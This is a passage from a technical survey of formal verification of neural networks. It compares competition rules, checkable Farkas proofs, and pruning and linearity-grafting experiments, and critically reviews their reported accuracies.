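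Since 2026 the input must lie exactly inside the region. The organisers run it on a fixed version of the software and then sort the result:

- If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that answered "verified" receives a penalty.
- If they do so only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but nobody else loses any.

Two tools can therefore give contradictory answers and both earn points. On a benchmark about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN decided all 50 instances, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, so at least one instance must have received both a proof and a counterexample. No tool received a penalty, which the tolerance rule would explain.

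Fixing the software version makes the verdict repeatable, but another machine may round differently, a weakness Szász and colleagues exploited. PyRAT's developers claim it accounts for rounding, but only when it runs on a CPU.

A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 verification problems written in C, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks. Its experiments run eight general-purpose software verifiers on these problems. The largest network has 170,000 parameters, about one eight-hundredth as many as VGG16. Such a proof would cover the rounded arithmetic itself, but so far researchers are attempting it on much smaller networks.

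### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers could also supply evidence for their "verified" answers. In the two-neuron example f = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), take the branch where z₁ ≤ 0, so that the first ReLU outputs 0. Write r₂ for the output of the second. If the property failed in this branch, some input would satisfy all of these inequalities:

2.5 − r₂ ≤ 0

r₂ − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 ≤ 0

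x₁ − 1 ≤ 0

−x₂ − 1 ≤ 0

Multiplying the four inequalities by 1, 1, ½ and ½ and adding them up cancels all the variables and leaves 0.5 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The four multipliers are therefore a complete proof for this branch. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Finding them may take a long search, but a small program can check them using only multiplication and addition of exact fractions.

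Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, built such a checker on this lemma and proved that the checker is sound. A user would then have to trust only the checker, which matters more as verifiers grow complicated or, like Vibecheck, come largely from an AI system. The drawback is that the proof can be very long, because every leaf of the search tree needs its own multipliers and some searches in the previous section produced over a billion subproblems.

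The competition's organisers eventually want to require checkable proofs. These would expose mistakes in the verifier's reasoning, including its rounding errors, but a property proved for a network in real arithmetic could still fail when the network runs in rounded arithmetic.

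## Experiments that prune weights or neurons before certification

Even the best verifiers leave many images undecided, so some researchers prune the network first. They delete weights or neurons, usually retrain what remains, and then run an ordinary verifier on the result. Any certificate applies only to the pruned network, so a fair test has to weigh the additional certificates against the accuracy lost in pruning.

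### How pruning could help a verifier

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero and leaves every neuron in place. Structured pruning removes whole neurons and all their incoming and outgoing weights. In a convolutional network, it removes channels, which are groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image.

Pruning could narrow the interval bounds. The range of a neuron's input z has half-width |W|d, a sum with one positive term for each non-zero weight, so deleting a weight makes the sum smaller. Narrower ranges are less likely to include zero, so fewer neurons may be unstable. Structured pruning also makes the matrices smaller, which saves memory and time on every bound computation. Setting individual weights to zero seldom saves either on a graphics processor, which takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number.

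The width of an interval depends on the total size of the weights, not their number. Most pruning methods delete the smallest weights, which contribute least to the width, and retraining can enlarge the others. In an early test, Tjeng and colleagues zeroed the smallest weights of an MNIST network and scaled up the rest to preserve each layer's total weight size. They hoped to get a smaller mixed-integer programme and fewer numerical problems. Omitting the rescaling did not appreciably change verification times or test errors.

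### Why a zeroed weight may not stabilise a neuron

Deleting a weight narrows a neuron's range but also moves its centre. For example, z = 2x₁ + x₂ ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 on the ball of radius 0.1 around (0, 0.5), so the neuron is active throughout the ball. Pruning by size deletes the smaller weight, which is on x₂, and the neuron's new input, 2x₁, ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. This range is narrower, but it includes both negative and positive values, so the neuron has become unstable. Only a neuron that loses all its incoming weights is sure to be stable, because its input is then constant.

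The two-neuron example, f = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1, shows a further danger. Deleting the weight on x₂ in the second neuron gives

2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁).

Pruning tightens the interval bound from −1.5 to −0.5, but both neurons remain unstable. The original network f never falls below 0.5, whereas the pruned network outputs −0.5 at (1, 1) and therefore fails.

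Deleting the second neuron entirely works better. It leaves g = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁), and since z₁ = x₁ + x₂ is at most 2, interval bounds alone prove that g ≥ 0.5. But a certificate for g can cover inputs that f misclassifies. Suppose the constant in both networks is 1.5 instead of 2.5, and take the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.9, −0.9). In this ball, z₁ is at most 0.2 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ is at least 1.6, so g is at least 1.3 and f is at most −0.1. The pruned network is therefore certified on the whole ball, even though the original misclassifies every input in it.

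### Sparse weights and the ReLU-stability loss

To test several techniques for making networks easier to verify, Xiao and colleagues added them one at a time to adversarial training on MNIST at ε = 0.1.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Unstable neurons per image | Verified accuracy | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 1,518 | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on weight size | 99.00% | 505 | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
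| + weights below 0.001 set to zero | 98.99% | 503 | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| + little-used ReLUs replaced | 98.94% | 278 | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| + ReLU-stability loss | 98.68% | 101 | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

The first row covers 100 images with a time limit of an hour each, while the others cover 10,000 images with a limit of 120 seconds each. Images that timed out are counted as taking the full time limit, so the fall from 2,970 to 22 seconds is larger than the real speed-up.

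Setting small weights to zero nearly halved the solving time but removed fewer than three unstable neurons per image. Solving was faster because the programmes were smaller, and the time needed to build them also fell, from 79 to 19 seconds. ℓ₁ regularisation had a much larger effect on stability. It adds the absolute values of the weights to the training loss, which favours smaller weights and therefore narrower intervals.

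For the fourth row, Xiao and colleagues looked for ReLUs that rarely switch. If a ReLU was active for fewer than 10% of the training images, they replaced it with zero, and if it was inactive for fewer than 10%, they replaced it with the identity function. This removed almost half of the remaining unstable neurons and lowered standard accuracy by 0.05 points.

The last row adds a penalty for instability itself. The obvious choice would check whether l and u have the same sign, but the sign function is flat on both sides of zero, so it gives training no gradient to follow. Xiao and colleagues used a smooth substitute, the ReLU-stability loss:

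−tanh(1 + lu).

The product lu is positive for a stable neuron, whose range excludes zero, and negative for an unstable one. A neuron with the range 0.6 to 1 has lu = 0.6 and a loss of −0.92. A neuron with the range −2 to 2 has lu = −4 and a loss of 0.995, close to the maximum of 1. The loss curve is nearly flat there, so the penalty has little effect on extremely unstable neurons and acts mainly on moderately unstable ones.

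On MNIST, the loss mostly made existing robustness provable. For the network trained without it, the verifier certified 91.58% of the images and found adversarial examples or errors for 5.55%, so true robustness was at most 94.45%. Training with the loss raised the certified share to 94.33%, while the upper limit barely changed, at 94.38%.

The results were less favourable on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, the loss raised verified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27% but reduced standard accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45%. The upper limit on true robustness, found using attacks and the verifier, also fell from 31.28% to 22.74%. The network trained with the loss may therefore be less robust, even though the verifier proved it robust on many more inputs. At ε = 2/255, the loss raised verified accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points and reduced standard accuracy by 3.5.

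### Removing weights compared with removing neurons

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of pruning. The researchers trained small networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, and ran three verifiers for up to ten minutes per problem. The table shows results for the most heavily pruned versions of an MNIST network with three hidden layers, at ε = 0.1. A problem counts as solved if the verifier either proved robustness or found an adversarial example.

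| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Solved by Marabou (of 19) | Solved by MIPVerify (of 20) | Solved by ERAN (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 32.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights pruned | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 34.6% | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Neurons pruned | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 17.0% | 18 | 16 | 20 |

The network with fewer neurons was easier to verify, although it had nearly twice as many weights as the weight-pruned one. It was also less accurate, and its robust accuracy under a simple attack fell by almost half. Guidotti and colleagues attribute the difference in how many problems were solved to how these verifiers encode a network. Deleting a neuron removes the variables and constraints that its ReLU adds, whereas deleting a weight mostly removes some arithmetic. In the solver's logs, the problems for neuron-pruned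 networks had less than a quarter as many integer variables as those for weight-pruned ones.

The order reversed with an incomplete version of ERAN, which only propagates bounds. It took 2.12 seconds per image for the unpruned network, 0.40 for the neuron-pruned one and 0.23 for the weight-pruned one. Such a method spends most of its time on arithmetic, so it runs faster with fewer weights.

The benefit of pruning disappeared quickly as networks got larger. After half the hidden neurons were removed from a network with 224, the three verifiers together solved only one MNIST problem. They solved most of the problems only when pruning left 44 neurons.

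Heavy pruning also caused numerical problems. On some networks, Marabou immediately reported that its query had no solution, which would mean that no adversarial example exists. Guidotti and colleagues suspected that the sparse matrices caused instability, and counted these answers as unsolved. MIPVerify sometimes returned invalid numbers, and its developers confirmed that such matrices caused problems for the solver. Pruning can therefore make false certificates more likely if the user trusts every answer.

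### Choosing what to delete

Deleting the smallest weights assumes that they matter least, which may not be true for robustness. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead uses training to choose which weights to delete. It gives every weight an importance score, initially proportional to the weight itself, and runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights. It adjusts the scores to minimise a robust training loss, permanently deletes the low-scoring weights, and then fine-tunes the rest.

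HYDRA was designed mainly to compress robust networks, and it did this better than deleting the smallest weights. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 82.7% standard accuracy and 51.9% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 before pruning. After 99% of its weights were pruned, these fell to 73.2% and 41.7% with HYDRA, and to 63.2% and 34.1% when the smallest weights were deleted.

Sehwag and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks with no verified accuracy contained subnetworks whose verified accuracy was close to the best then known. They used a loss from certified training to search for weights to delete, and left the remaining weights unchanged. Deleting weights can therefore be enough to make a network's robustness provable, but the search had the same objective as certified training.

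A later method adjusts an already trained network by linear programming. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, process one layer at a time and look for the weights and constants with the smallest total absolute value that meet three conditions on a set of validation images:

- The layer's outputs stay within a chosen distance of their old values.
- Every ReLU in that layer and the later ones stays in the same regime, active or inactive, as before.
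- The network still gives the correct class, if desired by a fixed margin.

Fixing the regimes makes the problem linear, so a standard solver can handle it. The conditions apply only at the validation images, not in the balls around them, so a verifier still has to certify each test image.

Baninajjar and colleagues report up to 76 times as many certified images as for the original MNIST networks, and up to 46 times as many as for networks pruned by weight size. These ratios don't show how many more images were certified. The test set had 200 MNIST images, so a 76-fold increase is possible only if the verifier had certified one or two images for the original network. For networks that detect epileptic seizures and irregular heartbeats, they report gains of up to 24 and 34 times, respectively.

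### Nine pruning methods on the same network

*Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* by Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) makes a broader comparison. They used a seven-layer convolutional network, the largest that their verifier, β-CROWN, could handle on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. They ran the verifier on 200 test images from each dataset, with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

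Pruning proceeded in rounds. In the unstructured methods, each round deleted a fifth of the remaining convolutional weights, reset the others to the values they had before training, and trained the network again. After 16 rounds about 3% of the weights were left, since 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.03. The methods differ in what they delete:

- Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights.
- SNIP deletes the weights to which the training loss is least sensitive.
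- Taylor pruning estimates from gradients how much each deletion would change the loss.
- HYDRA uses its learned importance scores.
- Structured magnitude pruning ranks channels by the total size of the weights that survive magnitude pruning. It deletes the lowest-ranked channels and restores the deleted weights in the others.
- Network slimming deletes the channels with the smallest scaling factors.

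The scaling factors belong to batch normalisation, a step before each ReLU that standardises a channel's values, multiplies them by a trainable factor γ and adds a constant. This step interferes with the ReLU-stability loss. If γ shrinks to a tenth and the range of a neuron shrinks from [−2, 2] to [−0.2, 0.2], the loss falls from 0.995 to −0.74, although the neuron is as unstable as before. Li and colleagues therefore introduced a normalised version:

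−tanh(1 + lu/γ²).

Dividing the loss by γ² cancels the change of scale. The loss also does not adjust γ, so that batch normalisation can be trained for the main objective. For a given range, the normalised loss is smaller when γ is large, so it penalises instability less in more important channels.

The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 2/255. "Stability" means the ReLU-stability loss of Xiao and colleagues, and "normalised" means the new version.

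| Pruning | Adversarial training: standard | Adversarial training: robust | Adversarial training: verified | Certified training: standard | Certified training: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% | 54.1% | 43.0% |
| Magnitude | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 61.0% | 50.1% |
| Magnitude, stability | 60.2% | 54.2% | 23.5% | 58.6% | 46.3% |
| Magnitude, normalised | 60.7% | 51.0% | 25.0% | 62.2% | 51.2% |
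| SNIP | 61.5% | 55.1% | 22.5% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| Taylor | 59.7% | 55.4% | 24.0% | 59.9% | 47.6% |
| HYDRA | 60.4% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 60.5% | 48.3% |
| HYDRA, normalised | 54.9% | 48.4% | 25.0% | 58.0% | 49.0% |
| Structured magnitude | 55.6% | 48.3% | 14.0% | 57.5% | 44.6% |
| Network slimming | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% | 59.2% | 47.5% |

After adversarial training, most pruned networks reached a verified accuracy of 22.5% to 26%, compared with 1.5% for the unpruned one, but they lost 20 percentage points or more of standard accuracy. Li and colleagues found that the share of unstable neurons generally fell as pruning continued. They see a direct trade-off between stability and accuracy, because a network with only stable neurons would be too simple to classify photographs well.

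True robustness may not have improved. It lies between 1.5% and 68.6% for the unpruned network, and between 26.0% and 49.6% for the one pruned by network slimming. Pruning raised the lower bound but reduced the upper one, so the gain in the lower bound could come entirely from the pruned network being easier to certify.

The trade-off between verified and standard accuracy was better on simpler images. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, HYDRA raised verified accuracy from 2.0% to 41.5%, while standard accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 91.2%. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, magnitude pruning with the normalised loss raised verified accuracy from 1.5% to 41.5% and lowered standard accuracy from 85.2% to 81.2%.

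After certified training, every pruning method in the results table found a network with higher verified and standard accuracy than the unpruned one. The best method, magnitude pruning with the normalised loss, raised verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.0% to 51.2% and standard accuracy from 54.1% to 62.2%. (The paper's abstract attributes this gain to "standard training", but the table lists it under certified training.) Li and colleagues call these pruned networks certified lottery tickets, after the hypothesis that large networks contain small ones that train equally well.

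At ε = 8/255 the gains were smaller. Plain magnitude pruning raised verified accuracy from 29.3% to 29.8% but lowered standard accuracy by about one percentage point. Compared with no pruning, the normalised loss raised verified accuracy from 29.3% to 31.5% and standard accuracy from 36.1% to 39.0%.

Structured pruning saved the most computation. Li and colleagues measured the savings with CROWN's linear bounds rather than the full search. Every three rounds of pruning removed about 30% of the channels and cut verification time by about half for networks trained with certified training and by 60% to 80% for those trained with adversarial training.

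### How far the numbers can be trusted

With 200 test images, a verified accuracy near 25% has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points. The rise from 1.5% to more than 22% is far too large to be due to chance. The ranking of the pruning methods could be due to chance, because 26.0% and 23.5% differ by only five images.

Li and colleagues also ran the verifier on the network from every pruning round, using the same 200 images each time, and reported the best result. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours networks that happened to do well on those images. This is a minor concern for adversarial training, where all the unstructured methods did best in the last round, with 3% of the weights. After certified training, the best networks kept anywhere from 4% to 79% of their weights or channels, so chance could have had more influence on which one was picked. Magnitude pruning did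 best at similar sparsities across different random starting values, which is some evidence that its result wasn't just chance. Choosing the sparsity on a separate set of images would have removed this bias.

They repeated the certified training with five sets of starting values and averaged the results, because single runs were unstable. They ran adversarial training only once per method, so those figures don't show how much results vary between runs.

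The advantage of the normalised loss is also uncertain. After certified training, it scored only 1.1 points higher than plain magnitude pruning, or about two images. The two methods also used different settings for weight decay, a separate penalty on large weights. When Li and colleagues replaced β-CROWN with interval bounds, five of the pruning methods came within 1.5 points of one another, and the original stability loss moved from last of the five to first.

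One of their own experiments limits the claim that pruning helps in general. To check HYDRA's published results, they pruned a different network on SVHN in a single step and fine-tuned it, again with certified training. Verified accuracy was about 49% without pruning. Magnitude pruning gave 49.5% when a tenth of the weights were kept and 47.5% when a hundredth were kept, while HYDRA gave 48.6% and 44.1% at the same sizes. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning after each round did worse than resetting the weights and training again. The gains therefore depend on repeated retraining, which took 16 times as long as training once.

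The unpruned network's verified accuracy of 43% is low for certified training on CIFAR-10 at this radius, and even the best pruned network falls well short of the 64.4% that De Palma later reported. Li and colleagues attribute their low figures to the small network they had to use for complete verification. Pruning may have helped partly by correcting poor training, which would also explain why standard accuracy rose.

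### Pruning neurons, tested on more images

Chen and colleagues provide a partial check, since they ran several neuron-pruning methods as baselines for grafting and verified 1,000 images. Tianlong Chen and Zhangyang Wang worked on both papers, so the check is not fully independent. It uses similar adversarial training, the same time limit and another convolutional network with seven layers. Each method removed half of the neurons. One selected those with the smallest outputs, another used gradients to find those that affected the result least, and a third adapted HYDRA to score neurons instead of weights. These are the results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255:

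| Neurons removed | Unstable neuron ratio | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 84.9% | 68.1% | 1.3% |
| Smallest outputs | 5.5% | 65.1% | 50.5% | 25.8% |
| Smallest gradients | 11.0% | 81.9% | 64.5% | 1.1% |
| HYDRA scores | 11.1% | 68.0% | 47.8% | 1.1% |

Removing the neurons with the smallest outputs reproduced the pattern that Li and colleagues found. Verified accuracy rose by about 24 points, while standard accuracy fell by 20. The other two methods removed as many neurons without raising verified accuracy, so the gain depended on which neurons a method removed. HYDRA still lost 17 points of standard accuracy.

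The trade-off was better on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, where the verifier could already certify 37.4% of the images. Removing the neurons with the smallest outputs raised this share to 47.3% and lowered standard accuracy from 80.0% to 75.1%.

In an MNIST network tested at ε = 0.1, the unstable neuron ratio alone did not predict verified accuracy. Before pruning, 31.3% of the network's neurons were unstable and its verified accuracy was 0.1%. Removing the neurons with the smallest outputs cut the ratio to 7.4% but raised verified accuracy only to 4.2%. Pruning with HYDRA left the ratio about twice as high, at 15.4%, but raised verified accuracy to 12.7%.

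None of these three methods uses stability to select neurons. Chen and colleagues also tried a rule that favours removing neurons that are both unimportant and unstable for many images. When they used this rule to set half of the neurons in the smaller CIFAR-10 network to zero, verified accuracy was 48.4% and standard accuracy was 73.2%. Verified accuracy was about one point higher, and standard accuracy about two points lower, than when they removed the neurons with the smallest outputs.

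## Experiments that replace neurons with linear functions

Pruning sets a neuron's output to zero, but a verifier can handle any other linear function az + b just as exactly, with no relaxation or split. Linearity grafting therefore replaces neurons with linear functions whose slope a and intercept b are learned in training. The aim is to remove as many unstable neurons as pruning does while losing less accuracy.

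### The example with one grafted neuron

Take the two-neuron network f = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) again, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and both inputs between −1 and 1. Grafting 0.5z onto the second neuron gives

f′ = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − z₂/2.

Only the first neuron still needs its upper line, z₁/2 + 1, so

f′ ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − z₂/2 = 1.5 − x₁ ≥ 0.5.

This bound is exact because f′ = 0.5 at (1, 1). The verifier finds it in one computation, while verifying the original network took two splits and five bounds.

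The proof covers only f′, which exceeds f by ReLU(z₂) − z₂/2 = |z₂|/2. Grafting therefore raises the output by up to 1, while pruning the neuron would raise it by up to 2. Grafting distorts this network less, but f can still fail where f′ is certified. For example, if the constant is 1.5 instead of 2.5, then on the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.9, −0.9), f′ is at least 0.3 but f is at most −0.1.

Fitting the ReLU more closely does not always help. The best straight-line fit between −2 and 2 is 0.5z + 0.5, which is never off by more than 0.5. But with that line the network outputs 0 at (1, 1), so the claim that its output stays positive becomes false. Grafting therefore relies on further training to find lines that suit the whole network.

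### How grafting works

Chen and colleagues start from an ordinary adversarially trained network and change it in stages:

1. Train the network for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) with fast adversarial training, which attacks each image with a single gradient step. An additional penalty keeps the gradients pointing in similar directions across the ball.
2. Count the images for which each neuron is unstable, using α,β-CROWN's bounds. Rank the neurons by this count and rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. This gives each neuron an instability score, rᵤ.
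3. Rank the neurons in the same way by the size of the gradient at their outputs. This gives a significance score, rₛ, which estimates how much the network's answers depend on the neuron.
4. Select the neurons with the highest values of γrᵤ − rₛ, and lower γ from 2 to 0 as the selection proceeds.
5. Replace each selected ReLU with its own function az + b.
6. Fine-tune the slopes, the intercepts and all the original weights for 100 more epochs.
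7. Run α,β-CROWN on the grafted network, with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

The factor γ sets how much instability counts relative to insignificance. Suppose neuron A has rᵤ = 0.9 and rₛ = 0.7, and neuron B has rᵤ = 0.5 and rₛ = 0.2. With γ = 2, A scores 1.1 and B scores 0.8, so A ranks first even though the network relies on it more. With γ = 1, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.3, so B ranks first. To graft 20% of the neurons, Chen and colleagues pick 5% with γ = 2, then 5% each with γ = 1.5, 1 and 0. The first picks are therefore mostly unstable neurons, and the last, made with γ = 0, are the least significant neurons left.

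A grafted neuron is linear for every input and every radius, no matter how loose the verifier's bounds are. But every neuron stays in place, so grafting does not make the network smaller or faster to run. On one network, the mask that marks the grafted neurons raised the training time per batch from 0.076 to 0.123 seconds.

On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with half its neurons replaced by linear functions, training only the slopes and intercepts of those functions gave 36.2% verified and 57.6% standard accuracy. Training the network's weights as well raised these to 39.1% and 62.2%.

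### More provable, less robust

The next table shows six networks before and after grafting half of their neurons. CNN-B has four layers, ConvBig has seven, and ConvHuge is a wider seven-layer network with 17.2 million parameters. The perturbation radius is 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for the other datasets.

| Network | Unstable neuron ratio | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Verified accuracy |
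|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvBig, MNIST | 31.3% → 5.9% | 99.3% → 98.7% | 97.1% → 92.7% | 0.1% → 82.3% |
| ConvBig, SVHN | 10.8% → 3.1% | 89.7% → 78.8% | 75.7% → 63.9% | 16.7% → 57.8% |
| CNN-B, CIFAR-10 | 15.9% → 5.4% | 79.95% → 74.08% | 62.23% → 58.76% | 37.4% → 50.4% |
| ResNet-4B, CIFAR-10 | 19.9% → 6.0% | 76.7% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 46.1% | 0.8% → 38.1% |
| ConvBig, CIFAR-10 | 17.8% → 4.3% | 84.9% → 62.2% | 68.1% → 47.7% | 1.3% → 39.1% |
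| ConvHuge, CIFAR-10 | out of memory → 4.4% | 90.7% → 62.6% | 73.6% → 49.4% | none → 28.3% |

Verified accuracy rose on every network, and robust accuracy fell on every network. For ConvBig on CIFAR-10, true robustness lay somewhere between 1.3% and 68.1% before grafting and between 39.1% and 47.7% afterwards. We know far more about the grafted network, but it may well be the less robust of the two. (The verified figures come from the first 1,000 test images and the others from the full test sets, so these limits are approximate.)

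Grafting worked best on MNIST, where it made most of the network's robustness provable and lowered standard accuracy by only 0.6 points. On the CIFAR-10 version of the same design, it lowered standard accuracy by almost 23 points. CNN-B falls in between, gaining 13 points in verified accuracy and losing about 6 in standard accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also tested CNN-B on images that pruned and unpruned networks tend to classify differently, which are usually harder. Grafting raised verified accuracy on these images from 9.0% to 20.7% and lowered standard accuracy from 54.1% to 51.4%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 111 images, so the gain would be 13 images and the loss three.

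Average verification time is a less reliable measure of progress. Grafting reduced it from 218 to 17 seconds on SVHN, but only from 46 to 43 seconds on ResNet-4B, even though the verifier certified almost fifty times as many images after grafting. The original ResNet-4B had such loose bounds that the verifier stopped early on many images. Grafting only 30% of its neurons more than tripled the average time, because the verifier no longer stopped early on as many images.

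### How many neurons to graft

Grafting more neurons always reduced the unstable neuron ratio, but it did not always raise verified accuracy. Each cell in this table gives verified accuracy followed by standard accuracy.

| Network | 30% grafted | 50% grafted | 80% grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvBig, MNIST | 59.4% / 99.1% | 82.3% / 98.7% | 82.4% / 98.6% |
| ConvBig, SVHN | 56.8% / 80.7% | 57.8% / 78.8% | 58.7% / 78.6% |
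| CNN-B, CIFAR-10 | 49.0% / 77.1% | 50.4% / 74.1% | 44.4% / 61.2% |
| ResNet-4B, CIFAR-10 | 24.5% / 63.7% | 38.1% / 60.1% | 39.7% / 57.6% |
| ConvBig, CIFAR-10 | 27.3% / 72.0% | 39.1% / 62.2% | 41.0% / 55.2% |
| ConvHuge, CIFAR-10 | out of memory / 90.2% | 28.3% / 62.6% | 32.3% / 40.8% |

On CNN-B, replacing 80% of neurons instead of 50% cut the unstable neuron ratio from 5.4% to 1.9%, but verified accuracy fell by 6 points because robust accuracy had dropped to 48.3%, leaving fewer robust predictions to verify. The 30% version looks like the better tradeoff for this network, since its verified accuracy is almost the same as the 50% version's and its standard accuracy is 3 points higher.

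Chen and colleagues present the result in the last row as scaling complete verification to models with 17 million parameters. Their introduction gives 32.3% verified accuracy at ε = 8/255, but the results table lists this figure at a much smaller radius, ε = 2/255, for the version with 80% of its neurons grafted. The network's standard accuracy also fell by more than half, from 90.7% to 40.8%.

Only 0.17% of the neurons in this version were unstable, so the network was almost a single linear function around a typical image. The verifier took 4 seconds per image on average and verified 32.3% of the images, close to the 33.4% that survived attack. The experiment therefore shows that one can verify a network of this size if it is nearly linear in each ball, but not that one can verify the original network or one that classifies equally well.

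Pruning and random grafting also made ConvHuge fit into memory, but the bounds were still too loose to verify more than a few inputs. The pruned versions reached at most 2% verified accuracy, and a version with half of its neurons grafted at random reached 1%.

### Whether the line or the choice of neurons matters more

Chen and colleagues argue that replacing a neuron with a trainable line is better than replacing it with zero because the line is more flexible. Their main comparison can't establish this, since the grafted networks differ from the pruned ones both in having trainable lines and in having neurons selected with instability taken into account. A separate test on CNN-B changes one of these at a time. Every modified network in this table has half of its neurons replaced.

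| Replacement | Neurons selected by | Unstable neuron ratio | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.9% | 80.0% | 62.2% | 37.4% |
| Zero | significance only | 10.2% | 79.1% | 61.8% | 42.5% |
| Zero | instability and significance | 5.6% | 73.2% | 57.8% | 48.4% |
| Trainable line | chance | 9.1% | 75.0% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| Trainable line | instability and significance | 5.4% | 74.1% | 58.8% | 50.4% |

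With the same selection rule, replacing neurons with zero reaches 48.4%, and replacing them with a trainable linear function reaches 50.4%, so 11 of the 13 points gained over the original network don't depend on the linear function. Choosing the neurons at random loses 8 points, even with trainable linear functions.

The last 2 points correspond to 20 images out of 1,000. With 1,000 images, a verified accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. Both networks were tested on the same images, so the error of the difference is smaller than for two independent samples, but the published totals don't show how much smaller. Each figure also appears to come from one training run. The network with the line also had slightly higher standard and robust accuracy, so the line probably helps a little.

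The difference may be small partly because the trained lines are fairly close to zero. In the grafted ConvBig network for CIFAR-10, the slopes centre on values between 0.1 and 0.3 and the intercepts on 0. A neuron with slope 0.1 and intercept 0 outputs a tenth of its input.

On ConvBig, the choice of neurons made an even larger difference. With trainable lines throughout, Chen and colleagues varied the selection rule and obtained these results:

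| Selection rule | Unstable neuron ratio | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −rₛ (significance only) | 10.4% | 82.4% | 2.1% |
| rᵤ − rₛ | 6.4% | 77.9% | 14.5% |
| 2rᵤ − rₛ | 4.3% | 62.2% | 38.9% |
| rᵤ (instability only) | 4.1% | 59.4% | 38.7% |
| γrᵤ − rₛ, with γ falling from 2 to 0 | 4.3% | 62.2% | 39.1% |

Lines on insignificant neurons achieved almost nothing, while lines on unstable neurons raised verified accuracy to nearly 39%. The significance score is still useful, because it preserved about 3 points of standard accuracy without reducing verified accuracy. The falling γ adds only 0.2 points to what a fixed γ of 2 achieves. (A share of 1,000 images has at most one decimal place, but the published figure for the falling γ is 39.12%, so it must come from an average or a different sample.)

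There is no matching experiment on ConvBig that replaces the neurons with zero, so we don't know how much of that network's 38-point gain came from using linear functions other than zero. Li and colleagues gained up to 24.5 points on CIFAR-10 by pruning alone, which suggests that large gains don't require such functions.

Other additions to the method changed accuracy about as much as the trainable line did. When Chen and colleagues also set small weights in the grafted CNN-B to zero, verified accuracy rose from 50.4% to 52.5% and standard accuracy from 74.1% to 76.3%. Adding either a penalty on weight size or the ReLU-stability loss instead gave 51.9% verified accuracy. Using all three together gave 52.55%, barely more than setting small weights to zero did alone. Grafting in small steps during fine-tuning raised standard accuracy to 75.4% but lowered verified accuracy to 49.0%.

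### Choosing neurons by their effect on the next layer

The instability score counts how often a neuron is unstable and ignores how much each case loosens the bounds. A neuron that ranges from −0.01 to 0.01 around every image gets the highest possible score, though its triangle is tiny. A later variant of grafting tries to correct this. It gives neuron j the weighted-interval score

max |wⱼₖ|(uⱼ − lⱼ),

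where wⱼₖ is the weight from neuron j to neuron k in the next layer. The maximum runs over a set of training images and over the neurons k already selected in the next layer. The selection therefore starts at the last hidden layer and works backwards. In each earlier layer it takes the top 15% by this score from among the 80% most unstable neurons, and fills the remaining places by instability alone.

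The score is an imperfect measure of relaxation error. Two neurons with the same outgoing weight score equally if one ranges from −2 to 2 and the other from −0.1 to 3.9, because both ranges have width 4. But the gap between the upper line and the ReLU at z = 0, −lu/(u − l), is 1 for the first neuron and less than 0.1 for the second, so removing the second neuron's ReLU helps the verifier much less.

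The variant's developers tested it by rerunning the 2022 method with their own training and then applying both selection rules. The cells below give verified accuracy, then standard accuracy, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

| Network | 2022 rule, as published | 2022 rule, rerun | Later variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B | 50.4% / 74.1% | 48.1% / 73.5% | 51.6% / 73.2% |
| ConvBig | 39.1% / 62.2% | 35.3% / 77.7% | 46.2% / 74.3% |
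| ConvHuge | 28.3% / 62.6% | 9.4% / 78.7% | 32.3% / 79.6% |

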